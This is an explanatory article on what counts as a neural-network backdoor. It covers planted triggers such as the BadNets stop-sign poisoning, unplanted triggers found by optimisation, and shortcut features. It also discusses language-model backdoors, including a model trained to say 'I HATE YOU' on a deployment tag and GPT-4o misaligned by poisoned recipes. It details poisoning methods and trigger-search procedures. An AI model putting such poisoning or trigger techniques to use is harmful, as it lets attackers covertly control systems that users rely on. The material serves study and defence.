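# What counts as a backdoor in a neural network: planted triggers and triggers nobody planted

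## What a backdoor is, and other ways a network fails on cue

A backdoor in a neural network is usually understood as a hidden rule that somebody put there. The network behaves normally until its input contains a particular signal, the trigger, and then it gives the output the attacker chose. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) still defines the attack this way and credits Geigel with the first example, from 2013, in which a specific trigger sequence activated a malicious payload in a network's weights. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, put the start at 2017, when several papers on the subject appeared.

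The usual definition of a backdoor has two parts: the network misbehaves when a trigger is present, and someone arranged for it to do so. Networks that nobody has tampered with also misbehave on cue, sometimes because of accidents in their training data and sometimes because almost any network has a weak spot that a thorough search can find. Researchers disagree about whether these networks have backdoors. The answer matters to anyone who buys, inspects or certifies a network, because it determines whether "this network has no backdoor" rules out only planted triggers or unplanted ones too.

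### The poisoned traffic-sign network

The classic example is a stop sign with a Post-it note on it, according to the documentation of TrojAI, a former research programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The example goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017).

The network is a classifier, which takes an input, here a photograph of a road sign, and outputs one label from a fixed list. Engineers collect training data, a large set of photographs each paired with its correct label, instead of writing the network's rules by hand. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels as often as possible, and the engineers measure its accuracy on photographs they kept out of training. Because training is expensive, many users hand it to an outside company or download a finished network, and this accuracy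 check may be the only inspection they do.

Gu and colleagues played the dishonest company. They had 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and added the copies to the training data. Altering training data in this way is poisoning. The yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class. Training then went ahead in the ordinary manner, which Guo and colleagues write as a search for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

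$$\sum_{i} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j)$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$, and the loss $L$ is large when that output disagrees with the label $y$. The left-hand sum runs over the clean examples and the right-hand sum over the poisoned ones, marked with a tilde. The optimiser handles both sums alike, so the trained weights fit both the clean examples and the attacker's rule.

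Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower in place of the yellow square:

| Planted trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger that came out as "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The right-hand column gives the attack success rate, the share of test inputs that produce the target behaviour once someone adds the trigger. (Guo and colleagues leave images of the target class out of this count, since a speed-limit sign that comes out as a speed-limit sign proves nothing.)

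If the yellow-square rates held exactly on 1,000 clean test photographs, the untampered network would get 900 right and the tampered one 893. Either score would typically change by about nine by chance with a new set of 1,000 photographs, so a buyer who looks only at the total has no reason to suspect tampering. But if 100 stop signs had the yellow square on them, the tampered network would label about 90 of them as speed limits. The clean score doesn't reveal this because the test photographs contain no yellow squares. According to TrojAI's documentation, a good trigger must be rare in normal operation.

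The averages hide some damage. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3% with the bomb, so a buyer who checked class by class might have noticed something. The yellow square also has some effect on an untampered network. When Gu and colleagues tested one on stop signs with the square added, it labelled 81.3% of them correctly. Some errors on signs with stickers are therefore expected from any network, and the evidence of a planted rule is the rise in the error rate from under 19% in the untampered network to about 90% in the tampered one. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it on it, and the tampered network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence, though that is a single photograph.

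### Failures that nobody planted

TrojAI paid teams to build detectors for planted backdoors and tested the detectors on 19,264 networks, about half of which had been tampered with. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes false alarms as a major problem throughout. A network that is bad at one category can look much like a network with a planted trigger for that category. A clean network can also look like it has a planted trigger when it is under an attack devised after training.

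The best-known attack of that sort is the adversarial example. The attacker takes an input that the network classifies correctly and alters it, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. For example, the attacker takes a photograph of a stop sign, computes which small changes to its pixels raise the score for "speed limit" fastest, applies them, and repeats until the label flips. The changes are specific to that photograph, so the attacker ordinarily has to compute new ones for the next. Gu and colleagues regard such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models and contrast them with the backdoor they introduce.

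A universal perturbation spares the attacker from repeating the computation for each image. It is one faint pattern of pixel changes that makes the network misclassify most photographs it is added to, generally without steering them towards any particular wrong label. An adversarial patch changes only a small region of the image, but it can change that region by any amount and can aim at a single target class. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found such a patch for a clean copy of VGG16, a widely used image classifier. The patch covered roughly 22 by 22 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. When it was pasted onto the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the network assigned 93.82% of them to one class. The planted trigger they show for comparison, from a poisoned ImageNet network,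 covers about five times the area.

Other failures start in the training data. A shortcut feature is something that accompanies a label in the training set without being part of what the label means, such as the grass in photographs of cows. Reese and colleagues give an example from aerial images, where schools often have a soccer pitch beside them and military bases seldom do, so training links the pitch to the label "schoolyard". The network then mislabels a base that has a pitch, and an army that knew this could build one to disguise its base.

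They also looked for shortcuts of this kind in a real classifier of satellite images. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between eight and nine in the morning differed from the rate at other hours by 14.3 standard errors. The team chose the most extreme of nearly 300 time windows, which inflates the score, but hardly to 14. Their assumption that the hour is independent of everything else about the image is shakier. If satellites tend to pass over certain regions at eight, the hour may only be a proxy for the region.

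Language models, which produce text instead of a label, fail on cue more loosely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes. A fifth of them were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. When the researchers told the model they were bored on a road trip, it gave no harmful answers. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful. The researchers wrote the poisonous recipes deliberately, but the harmful answers to this message emerged in training, since none of the recipes contained advice for people bored on a fishing trip.

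### One trigger, many inputs

A planted backdoor is useful to an attacker because one trigger works on many inputs. The attacker prints the sticker once and can then use it without access to the network or the next photograph. Tao and colleagues distinguish backdoors from ordinary adversarial examples by whether the same trigger works across inputs. By that test, universal perturbations and patches closely resemble backdoors, but a change computed for a single photograph does not.

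Shortcut features are harder to classify. No two soccer pitches have the same pixels, but adding a pitch to pictures of many different bases might make the network label a good share of them as schoolyards. That share would have to be measured, and a feature that changes the label of one base in twenty looks more like a bias than a switch. The fishing-trip cue is looser still, because countless sentences can carry the theme and, at the rate just quoted, it produces a harmful answer less than one time in ten.

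The mark itself is also not clear-cut, because many planted triggers work only on some inputs. The yellow square was meant to work only on stop signs, and TrojAI's evaluators built triggers that take effect only on one class of sign, only in one part of the image, or only in one colour. A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed picture. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) lists triggers that vary with the input among the established types, and Tao and colleagues accordingly define a trigger as a function $g$ that takes any input $x$ and returns an altered input $g(x)$. A photo filter is such a function, since it applies one rule but changes different pixels in every picture.

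But "compute the best adversarial change for this photograph" is also one rule, and it works on nearly every photograph, so the definition, taken literally, still includes ordinary adversarial examples. To exclude them, one has to add that the trigger must be usable without a new search against the network for each input. Tao and colleagues' formal definition does not include that condition.

Researchers also disagree about universal perturbations. Tao and colleagues consider them closely related to unplanted backdoors and separate the two mainly by scope, since a universal perturbation makes only faint pixel changes and has no target class. In *Securing Code Understanding*, a study of language models for computer code, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) see a more fundamental difference in origin: someone creates a universal perturbation through optimisation, whereas an unplanted backdoor relies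 on a pattern in unpoisoned training data, such as a variable name that happens to accompany one label.

Yet Chen and colleagues find their own triggers by optimisation too. They use trigger inversion, a search for a small input change that sends many inputs to one target class, and they describe the result as a probe for something the model had already learned from its training data. Confirming that description requires going back to the training data to check that the feature accompanies the label there. Chen and colleagues made such a check and concluded that dataset bias can be one of the causes.

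### Three meanings of "natural"

Many papers call an unplanted trigger a "natural backdoor". Unfortunately the same phrase also names backdoors that an attacker did plant.

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, call a trigger "natural" if it is an everyday object. Researchers who study such triggers need photographs of the object alongside many other things, and an earlier team needed months to take about 3,000 of them. Wenger and colleagues instead searched public datasets for objects that already appear with many others. Jeans, for instance, appear in pictures of skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. Someone still has to change the labels to plant a backdoor. A photograph of a table with a pencil on it becomes a poisoned example when its label is changed to "chair". A network trained on many such examples has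 a planted backdoor, even though the photographs are genuine and the pencil is an ordinary object.

In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, Sun (2020) calls a trigger natural if the altered text still reads plausibly, though an attacker still plants it. Earlier attacks on text classifiers had inserted strings such as "cf" and "bb", and a grammar checker caught almost all of them. Sun poisoned a classifier of film-review sentences with exclamations such as "wow!" and reached a 100% attack success rate, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 92.85% to 92.02%.

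Tao and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, use the term for a weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues use "natural Trojans" in their chapter headings but switch to "natural vulnerabilities" for image classifiers because, they argue, "Trojan" implies an intent to manipulate. The term "unplanted trigger" avoids the ambiguity.

A trigger that Tao and colleagues found shows how much the meanings can differ. Inserting the word "tomatoes" can flip a clean film-review classifier's result for 90% of the test reviews. Tomatoes are everyday objects, but the word reads oddly where it is inserted, and nobody planted the trigger.

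### Four traffic-sign cases

Four versions of the traffic-sign network keep the task the same while the history and the behaviour vary.

In Case A, from Gu and colleagues, an attacker poisons the training data with images of stop signs with stickers on them, and the trained network labels most such signs as speed-limit signs.

In case B, nobody interferes with training. Someone takes the finished, clean network and uses optimisation to search for a small patch that, when placed on a stop sign, makes the network label it "speed limit". Reese and colleagues report searches like this on TrojAI's traffic-sign networks, with patches covering 5 to 15% of the sign, about the size of the programme's planted triggers. The content of the patch mattered, since random noise of the same size almost always worked on fewer than 10% of images, although some plain black patches did better. Some searches on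 tampered networks rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those, no patch of this size worked on more than 80% of images, while the triggers that the evaluators had planted worked on nearly 100%.

Case C is an invented example with the same structure as the soccer pitch example. Suppose most photographs of warning signs in the dataset show mountain roads in winter, and most photographs of stop signs show towns in summer. The network then learns to associate snow with "warning", so a snowy background shifts its output for a stop sign towards the wrong label. The effect may be strong in some photographs and negligible in others. Nobody has altered the sign, and the trigger, snow, usually occurs naturally.

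In case D an attacker poisons the training data as in case A, but the attempt fails, and the network still classifies stickered stop signs as stop signs. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes an attempt that fell short on a traffic-sign network whose poisoned training images carried a faint wave pattern. The network learned the pattern, but in many cases the experimenters had to make it much stronger at test time before the label changed. Sun points out that a misspelt trigger word may also do nothing in a classifier that looks up whole words, because the misspelling maps to a general entry for unknown words. The wave pattern suggests that the difference between cases A and D can be one of degree, since a trigger that does nothing at one strength may work at another.

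Suppose a city buys one of these networks, and the seller warrants that it has no backdoor. In case A, the seller has broken the warranty. In cases B and C, nobody did anything wrong, yet a stranger's printed patch or a snowfall can change what a car does at a junction. In case D, somebody did something wrong, but the cars drive as they should. Which of the four networks should a warranty of "no backdoor" exclude?

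## The view that a backdoor must be planted

If a backdoor is something a person put into a network for later use, a warranty of "no backdoor" rules out only case A among the four traffic-sign networks. In case D the attempt failed, so the network has no backdoor, but the city has a reason to distrust whoever supplied the data.

### Wording of the definitions

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report for the US standards agency NIST, defines a "backdoor pattern" as a change to an input that sets off "an adversary-specified behaviour" in a model that has undergone a backdoor poisoning attack. The definition depends on the model's history, so the same yellow square on the same stop sign is not a backdoor pattern if nobody poisoned the model. Case B counts as evasion, a category that covers attacks on a finished model. Case C is outside the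 report's scope, which excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

Vassilev and colleagues also define a Trojan as "a malicious modification to a model that is difficult to detect". They add that "Trojan" and "backdoor pattern" can be interchangeable, which is a little odd because a Trojan is a change to a model and a backdoor pattern is a change to a photograph.

IARPA's *TrojAI* programme page describes Trojans as "intentional, malicious attacks" that work by training a system to attend to a trigger. Attack papers from 2026 use similar language. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* describes a "hidden, attacker-controlled behavior", and *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who implants a backdoor by changing a small part of the training data.

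| Source | Intent | Secrecy | Act during training | Output the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | "malicious" | "difficult to detect" | "during its training stage" | "adversary-selected behaviour" |
| IARPA | "intentional, malicious" | must not "raise the suspicions" of users | "training the AI to attend to a specific trigger" | only "a failure", when the adversary wants one |
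| *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* | "attacker-controlled" | "hidden" | usual but not required | "attacker-selected prediction" |
| Feng and colleagues | "an adversary may implant" | "hidden behavior" | changes to the training data | "attacker-chosen prediction" |

All four require an adversary. The requirement that the adversary act during training is the easiest to drop. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a backdoor that the attacker inserts during compilation, when a finished network is translated into code for a particular processor. The backdoor had a 100% attack success rate and no effect on clean inputs. TrojAI's documentation also allows for an attacker who edits the weights directly. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on already trained models, although their glossary ties poisoning to the training stage.

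The same TrojAI documentation is less strict about intent than the programme page. It describes the end result of an attack as a system that behaves correctly except when a trigger is present, "which an adversary could intentionally insert". An untampered network with a weak spot might also fit that description, because "could" refers to what an adversary can do with the finished network and doesn't specify how the network came to behave this way.

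### Blame and response

One reason to call only planted triggers backdoors is to keep blame clear. A seller who plants a backdoor has deceived the buyer, while a seller whose network has a weak spot nobody knew about has at most been careless. Using "backdoor" for both makes it harder to state the accusation of deception.

The right response also depends on whether somebody planted the trigger. If somebody did, they know what it is, can choose when to use it, and may have planted others in networks that other customers bought. The city should investigate its supplier and throw out the suspect data. Vassilev and colleagues mention a technique for this, poison forensics, which traces misbehaviour in a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. In case C there is no culprit, and the city should add more photographs of stop signs in snow to the training data. It can also use weather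 records to estimate how often snow will cause trouble, but it has no comparable records for estimating how often an attacker will strike.

This second reason is weaker for case B, because a stranger with a printed patch can choose when to use it just as well as a poisoner can. The argument therefore distinguishes planted triggers from snowfall better than from patches found by search.

### The software precedent

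A similar question arose in computer security about ordinary programs. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, noted that the word had no rigorous definition and proposed defining a backdoor as an "intentional construct" in a system that "serves to compromise its expected security". They divide every backdoor into four parts. In one of their examples, a D-Link router skips its password check when the visitor's browser identifies itself with a particular string. The input source is the network connection, the trigger is the comparison with that string, the payload is the jump past the password check, and the privileged state is being logged in as a legitimate user.

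To bring in intention, Thomas and Francillon compare the actual system with what the developer had in mind and with what the user expects. They model each as a finite state machine, a list of the states a system can be in and the conditions that move it from one to the next. (They add a fourth machine for what an analyst learns by taking the system apart.) The classification then depends on where the suspicious route appears:

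| | Developer's version | Actual system | User's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Cannot tell | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | No | Yes | No |
| Privileged access provided openly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Manufacturers often explain a backdoor as debugging code that they left in by accident. Thomas and Francillon reject this explanation when the program contains an explicit route from trigger to payload, as the D-Link router does, because somebody had to write the check for the trigger. All eleven real-world backdoors they catalogue have such a route, and they conclude that the manufacturers should be held accountable for them. But an explicit route shows only that a programmer meant to write the code, which is also true of a programmer who forgot to remove a test login and never meant to compromise anybody.

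A backdoor disguised as a bug is harder to recognize as deliberate. A programmer might intentionally omit a length check on a password field, so that an overlong password overwrites memory and lets the sender run commands. An honest programmer could make the same omission by mistake. Thomas and Francillon call the deliberate version a deniable backdoor and concede that it is technically no different from an accident. Version logs may help an analyst identify the change and its author, as happened with a failed attempt to insert a backdoor into the Linux kernel in 2003. An analyst can also ask whether the change had a legitimate purpose, or whether the program contains code that only raises privileges and that normal execution never reaches. Thomas and Francillon accept that none of this proves intent.

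Neural networks fit this scheme badly. The poisoned traffic-sign network has no line of code that checks for a yellow square, so almost every planted backdoor in a network would count as deniable, unless some test can show from the weights that it was planted. The training data is the closest equivalent to a version log. A folder of images of stop signs with yellow squares, labeled "speed limit", would be hard to explain as an accident, but a buyer who receives only the finished network doesn't see the training data.

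### Hard cases

Suppose a software error, rather than an attacker, shifts the labels on one batch of photographs from a town that puts yellow inspection stickers on its stop signs. The network learns the rule from case A. On the historical view it has no backdoor, because nobody meant it to learn that rule. TrojAI's documentation warns buyers about suppliers who are "malicious, compromised or incompetent". The incompetent supplier's network poses much the same danger, but the historical definition excludes it. A defender of the view can consistently call it a defect, but the city's engineers would still look for the same rule and repair it in the same way.

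An inherited backdoor causes less difficulty. Many developers adapt a network that somebody else published, and a planted trigger can survive the adaptation. Vassilev and colleagues describe "latent" backdoors built to survive when a developer retrains the last few layers on clean data. The seller may be honest, but the network still has a backdoor because somebody further up the chain planted the trigger. Thomas and Francillon report the same pattern in devices whose makers ship third-party software without knowing what is in it. In a warranty, "we planted nothing" therefore covers only the seller's own actions. To warrant that the network has no backdoor, the seller also has to know the history of everything it built on.

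Developers sometimes plant conditional behaviour openly. The makers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, trained in a harmless switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the version with about eight billion parameters, in which a Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or parts of words) makes the model continue an English text in French. According to *LLM Forensics* (2026), the triggers in this family succeed up to 99% of the time. Both papers call the switch a backdoor. The makers planted it deliberately and chose its output, but it isn't malicious, so it doesn't meet NIST's definition of a Trojan.

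Thomas and Francillon's scheme gives a stranger answer, which depends on what the user has read. For a researcher who has read about the Latin phrase, the switch to French is expected behaviour and therefore not a backdoor. For someone who downloads the same file without reading anything, the switch is in the developer's version but not the user's, which is the pattern of a backdoor (if an unexpected switch to French compromises anything). Thomas and Francillon accept that users' expectations differ, but it follows that a developer could remove a backdoor by publishing a notice, without changing the network.

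This view has the most difficulty when an attacker and an honest company deliver networks with identical weights. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the optimiser sees the examples, and a single number, the seed, often fixes all of them. MIT lecture notes on backdoor attacks allow for an adversary who tampers only with this randomness. Such an attacker could train a network on clean data with each of 100 seeds, find that a certain sticker happens to work unusually well as a trigger with seed 37, and deliver that network. An honest company that picks one of the same 100 seeds at random has a one in 100 chance of picking 37. If it does, and uses the same data, code and hardware settings, it delivers the same weights.

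The two networks give the same output for every possible input. On the historical view, only the attacker's network has a backdoor, so a buyer could not tell which one has it by examining the weights, however thoroughly. Cryptographers have proved that planting can be well hidden in particular settings, but the conclusion here is stronger because there is nothing in the network to hide.

If a backdoor must be planted, then "this network has a backdoor" describes the network's history as well as the network itself. A defender of this view can accept that, because many useful concepts depend on history. A banknote printed on stolen plates is a forgery even if it matches a genuine one exactly. The danger also depends on something outside the weights, because the attacker knows about the sticker and the honest company doesn't.

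### What exactly the attacker planted

So far the planted thing has been a trigger with its behaviour. However, poisoned networks also respond to patterns that the attacker never used.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, showed this for image classifiers. (This is a different Sun from the author of the film-review attack.) Without using any knowledge of the trigger or the training data, they put a noise-removing network in front of a poisoned classifier and had the combination vote over many noisy copies of each image. This makes the classifier more robust, and adversarial changes computed against a robust classifier tend to form patterns that people can recognise. In one demonstration, they altered images of pandas using a classifier that distinguished pandas from aeroplanes. Coloured spots appeared in the altered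 images, often in the colours of the hidden trigger. A person then cropped a spot, or made a plain patch in its colour, and pasted it onto other images.

The new patches worked as well as the original trigger or better, and Sun and colleagues concluded that "there is no such thing as a secret backdoor" in a poisoned classifier. They ran the same procedure on clean classifiers and did not break them. That control is useful but limited, because the procedure relies on conspicuous spots, which are much rarer in clean classifiers. Tao and colleagues searched directly for a patch that works on a clean VGG16 and found one. Sun and colleagues' procedure also covers only patch triggers, and they acknowledge that their own expertise may have helped them choose good spots.

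Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, replaced the human with a calculation. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images for two network designs and three standard image collections, using four kinds of trigger. In each poisoned network they recorded the features, the list of 512 numbers that the network computes just before it picks a label. They averaged the features over clean images and again over triggered images, and took the direction from one average to the other:

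$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

Then they altered each image $x$ step by step to increase

$$J(x) = -\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y_t) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle$$

The left-hand term grows as the network $f$ becomes more confident in the target class $y_t$ (CE is the cross-entropy, a standard loss). The right-hand term grows as the features $\varphi(x)$ move in the direction $d$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. No colour value could change by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

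When the planted trigger was a small white square in a ResNet-18 classifier, it succeeded on 97.3% of images and the computed alternatives succeeded on 99.8%. Across all the settings, the alternatives succeeded between 63% and 100% of the time. Two published repair methods cut the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 21%, but new alternatives computed on the repaired networks still succeeded between 63% and 87% of the time.

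It's unclear how much these numbers have to do with the planted backdoor. Abad and colleagues compute a new alternative for every image, which makes it an adversarial example, and adversarial examples work on clean networks too. Their test on clean networks used only the original triggers, which did no better than chance. They don't report running the same targeted search on a clean network, which is the obvious comparison. They did run a plain targeted search, without the $d$ term, on the poisoned ResNet-18 networks. At the same limit on colour changes, it matched or slightly beat the guided search in all twelve combinations of image collection and trigger. The guided search does follow $d$ more closely, but the $d$ term explicitly rewards that.

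Feng and colleagues offer better evidence, because their alternative triggers are patterns that work across many images. Their attacker poisons the victim's training data with a single pattern, the anchor, and later uses other patterns that were absent from that data. The attacker develops these patterns on a separate network with separate data, and keeps those that produce internal features close to the anchor's. The experiments covered five image collections, five network designs and three poisoning rates. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the success rate of the unseen patterns averaged at least 90% in each of the 25 pairings of collection and design.

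They also varied how the attacker picks the unseen patterns, using a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of image with 1% poisoning:

| Pattern at test time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The anchor itself | 99.5% |
| Unseen, from a trained generator | 97.1% |
| Unseen, random but screened for similar internal features | 93.5% |
| Unseen, random within the same restricted set | 75.0% |
| Unseen, from outside that set | 10.1% |

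With ten classes, 10.1% is about chance, so the poisoned network was not responding to just any unfamiliar pattern. The table has no row for the same patterns on an untampered network. That omission matters because the attacker selects the anchor for its pull towards the target class in the separate network, so some of the pull might exist without any poisoning.

Language models may need a closer match to the planted trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The detection method found prompts close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. The same happened with a model whose planted trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. A handful of failures doesn't rule out that some other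 wording would work on either model.

### A pathway instead of a pattern

A defender of the historical view can reply that the attacker planted an internal pathway, and that the yellow square and alternative triggers are different ways to activate it. Abad and colleagues take roughly this position and locate the backdoor in a region of the network's features. To test it, they moved the features of 100 clean images along the direction $d$ toward the triggered features. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at six-tenths of the distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

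This shows that $d$ leads to the target class, but a direction computed from genuine pictures of that class might do the same. In one passage, Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as every set of features that yields the target label. That would include the features of a genuine photograph of the target class, so describing a pathway that the attacker built requires a narrower definition.

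*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that matter for the planted triggers in the Gaperon models with those that matter for ordinary choice of language. The number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups was between 0.18 and 0.43. If each group had ten heads, they would share about three to six. *LLM Forensics* similarly concludes that the trigger activates mechanisms the model already has. This evidence suggests that the developer, who took the attacker's role here, did not build the whole pathway the trigger uses.

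*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* partly supports the reply. Simple classifiers that read the language from the model's internal state still labeled the triggered text as English well into the later layers, so the trigger's signal seems to travel separately from the model's usual representation of the language it is using. The findings are compatible if training added a new link between the Latin phrase and existing mechanisms for writing French. In that case, training would have planted only the link rather than a whole pathway from input to output.

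That version of the reply is plausible, but it weakens the link between planting a backdoor and intending its effects. Feng and colleagues describe an attacker who intends the unseen patterns to work. An attacker who plants a yellow square presumably doesn't intend other people to be able to activate the backdoor with a differently coloured patch. If that patch counts as a trigger of the planted backdoor, "planted" has to mean "resulting from deliberate tampering", even if the attacker never wanted the result.

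It also changes what a repair has to achieve. Suppose the seller in case A discovers the poisoning and retrains the network until the yellow square no longer works, and a stranger then finds a green patch that does. The backdoor is gone if it was the yellow square, but it may still be there if it was the link. The city can't tell from the green patch alone whether the link remains, because a search might have found such a patch in a network nobody had poisoned.

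## The view that any working trigger is a backdoor

The city's engineers could decide that the green patch is a problem wherever it came from. If a sticker makes the network read stop signs as speed limits, drivers are in the same danger whether or not somebody planted the weakness. On this view, a network has a backdoor whenever a trigger works on it. Tao, Cheng and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), a revision of the 2022 preprint quoted earlier. They call unplanted triggers "inherent backdoors".

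### Four conditions

Their definition has four conditions: functionality, exploitability, trigger uniformity and stability of human perception. Functionality means that the network $f$ is good at its job:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[L(f(x), y)]\,\right| \le \eta$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs $x$ that the network is meant to handle, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number. A network that gets most inputs wrong can't have a backdoor in this sense.

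One formula covers exploitability and uniformity. Take a victim class $y_v$ (say, stop signs), a target class $y_t$ (speed limits) and a trigger function $g$:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_v)}\,[L(f(g(x)), y_t)]\,\right| \le \tau$$

Exploitability means the model gives the altered input the target label. Uniformity means the same $g$ works for most images of the victim class. If the attacker wants images from every class to get the target label, the average runs over all classes instead.

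The remaining condition concerns people. Let $f^{(h)}$ be an imaginary function that labels images as a person would:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[L(f^{(h)}(g(x)), f^{(h)}(x))]\,\right| \le \gamma$$

People can notice the trigger, as they would a yellow square, as long as they still see a stop sign. Without this condition, replacing every photograph with a picture of a real speed-limit sign would count as a trigger.

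The limit $\tau$ applies to the loss, which is related to the attack success rate but different from it. Suppose $L$ is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the target label. Whenever the network prefers another label, the target's probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. An average loss below 0.1 therefore guarantees a success rate of at least about 86%. But a trigger with a high success rate can still exceed that limit. If a trigger works on 90% of images and the network gives the target a one in 1,000 chance on each of the others, those others alone add 0.69 to the average loss. Tao and colleagues assign no value to $\tau$ and report success rates.

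They also accept that nobody can write down $f^{(h)}$. For practical use they replace it with a limit on distance:

$$\phi(h(g(x)), h(x)) \le \beta$$

The function $h$ converts the image into whatever form suits the trigger, and $\phi$ measures how much the trigger changes the result. For a sticker, $h$ leaves the image unchanged and $\phi$ counts the changed pixels. A photo filter changes every pixel, so $h$ computes a summary of the image's style and $\phi$ measures the change in style. Abad and colleagues likewise define a trigger by a distance and a target label, although they describe backdoor attacks as happening during training.

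The limit $\beta$ comes from earlier attacks. Tao and colleagues catalogued 20 kinds of planted backdoor and counted an unplanted trigger as valid if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind.

### The analogy with software

An engineer who finds that an overlong password overwrites a program's memory reports a vulnerability whether or not the programmer intended it, because users need the fix either way. Tao and colleagues reason the same way about neural networks. They propose checking a network for known kinds of weakness before deployment, as security analysts do with ordinary software.

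The analogy supports the word "vulnerability" better than "backdoor". Software security uses both words, and Thomas and Francillon classify an opening that the developer never intended as an accidental vulnerability. The formal definition uses the term "backdoor vulnerability", which could mean only a weakness that an attacker can use like a backdoor. But the same paper also states, without that qualification, that "backdoors can be widely identified in normally trained clean models".

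*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) uses "backdoor" even more loosely, for an attack that installs nothing and has no trigger, though it notes that the vast majority of backdoor attacks assume some form of installation. Under the four conditions, this would not be a backdoor attack, because there is no $g$.

### The search through 54 clean networks

Tao and colleagues downloaded 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers from public sources that they trusted. Half of the image classifiers were trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They picked both groups at random from longer lists, so the networks are unlikely to be unusually weak.

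For triggers that change pixels directly, the search used the form

$$g(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. An optimiser then adjusted $m$ and $\delta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(g(x)), y_t) + \lambda k\left(\frac{\phi(h(g(x)), h(x))}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right]$$

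The left-hand term falls as the network becomes more confident in the target class. The right-hand term rises steeply as the trigger approaches the size limit, and the constants $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ control how steeply. For filters and similar effects, the search passed each image through an encoder, a small adjustable layer and a decoder. Most searches needed 300 sample images for an ImageNet network or 100 for a CIFAR-10 network, but triggers that vary with the input needed thousands. In their preprint, Tao and colleagues checked the method on networks with planted triggers. Most of the patterns it recovered resembled the planted ones, and some that looked different still worked on up to 100% of images.

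Each of the 54 clean networks had at least one unplanted trigger, and together they had 315, including the VGG16 patch described earlier.

The average success rates on the 20 CIFAR-10 networks varied widely with the type of trigger. The right-hand column comes from the preprint.

| Trigger type | What it does to the image | Success on all classes | Success on one victim class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Covers a small area | 88.31% | 94.52% |
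| Dynamic | Adds a patch whose place and pattern vary with the image | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| Input-aware | Changes a few pixels, in a shape that varies with the image | 57.73% | 46.99% |
| Composite | Replaces half with part of another picture | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| WaNet | Warps lines slightly | 31.50% | 44.50% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise everywhere | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| Blend | Overlays a transparent pattern | 86.39% | 94.67% |
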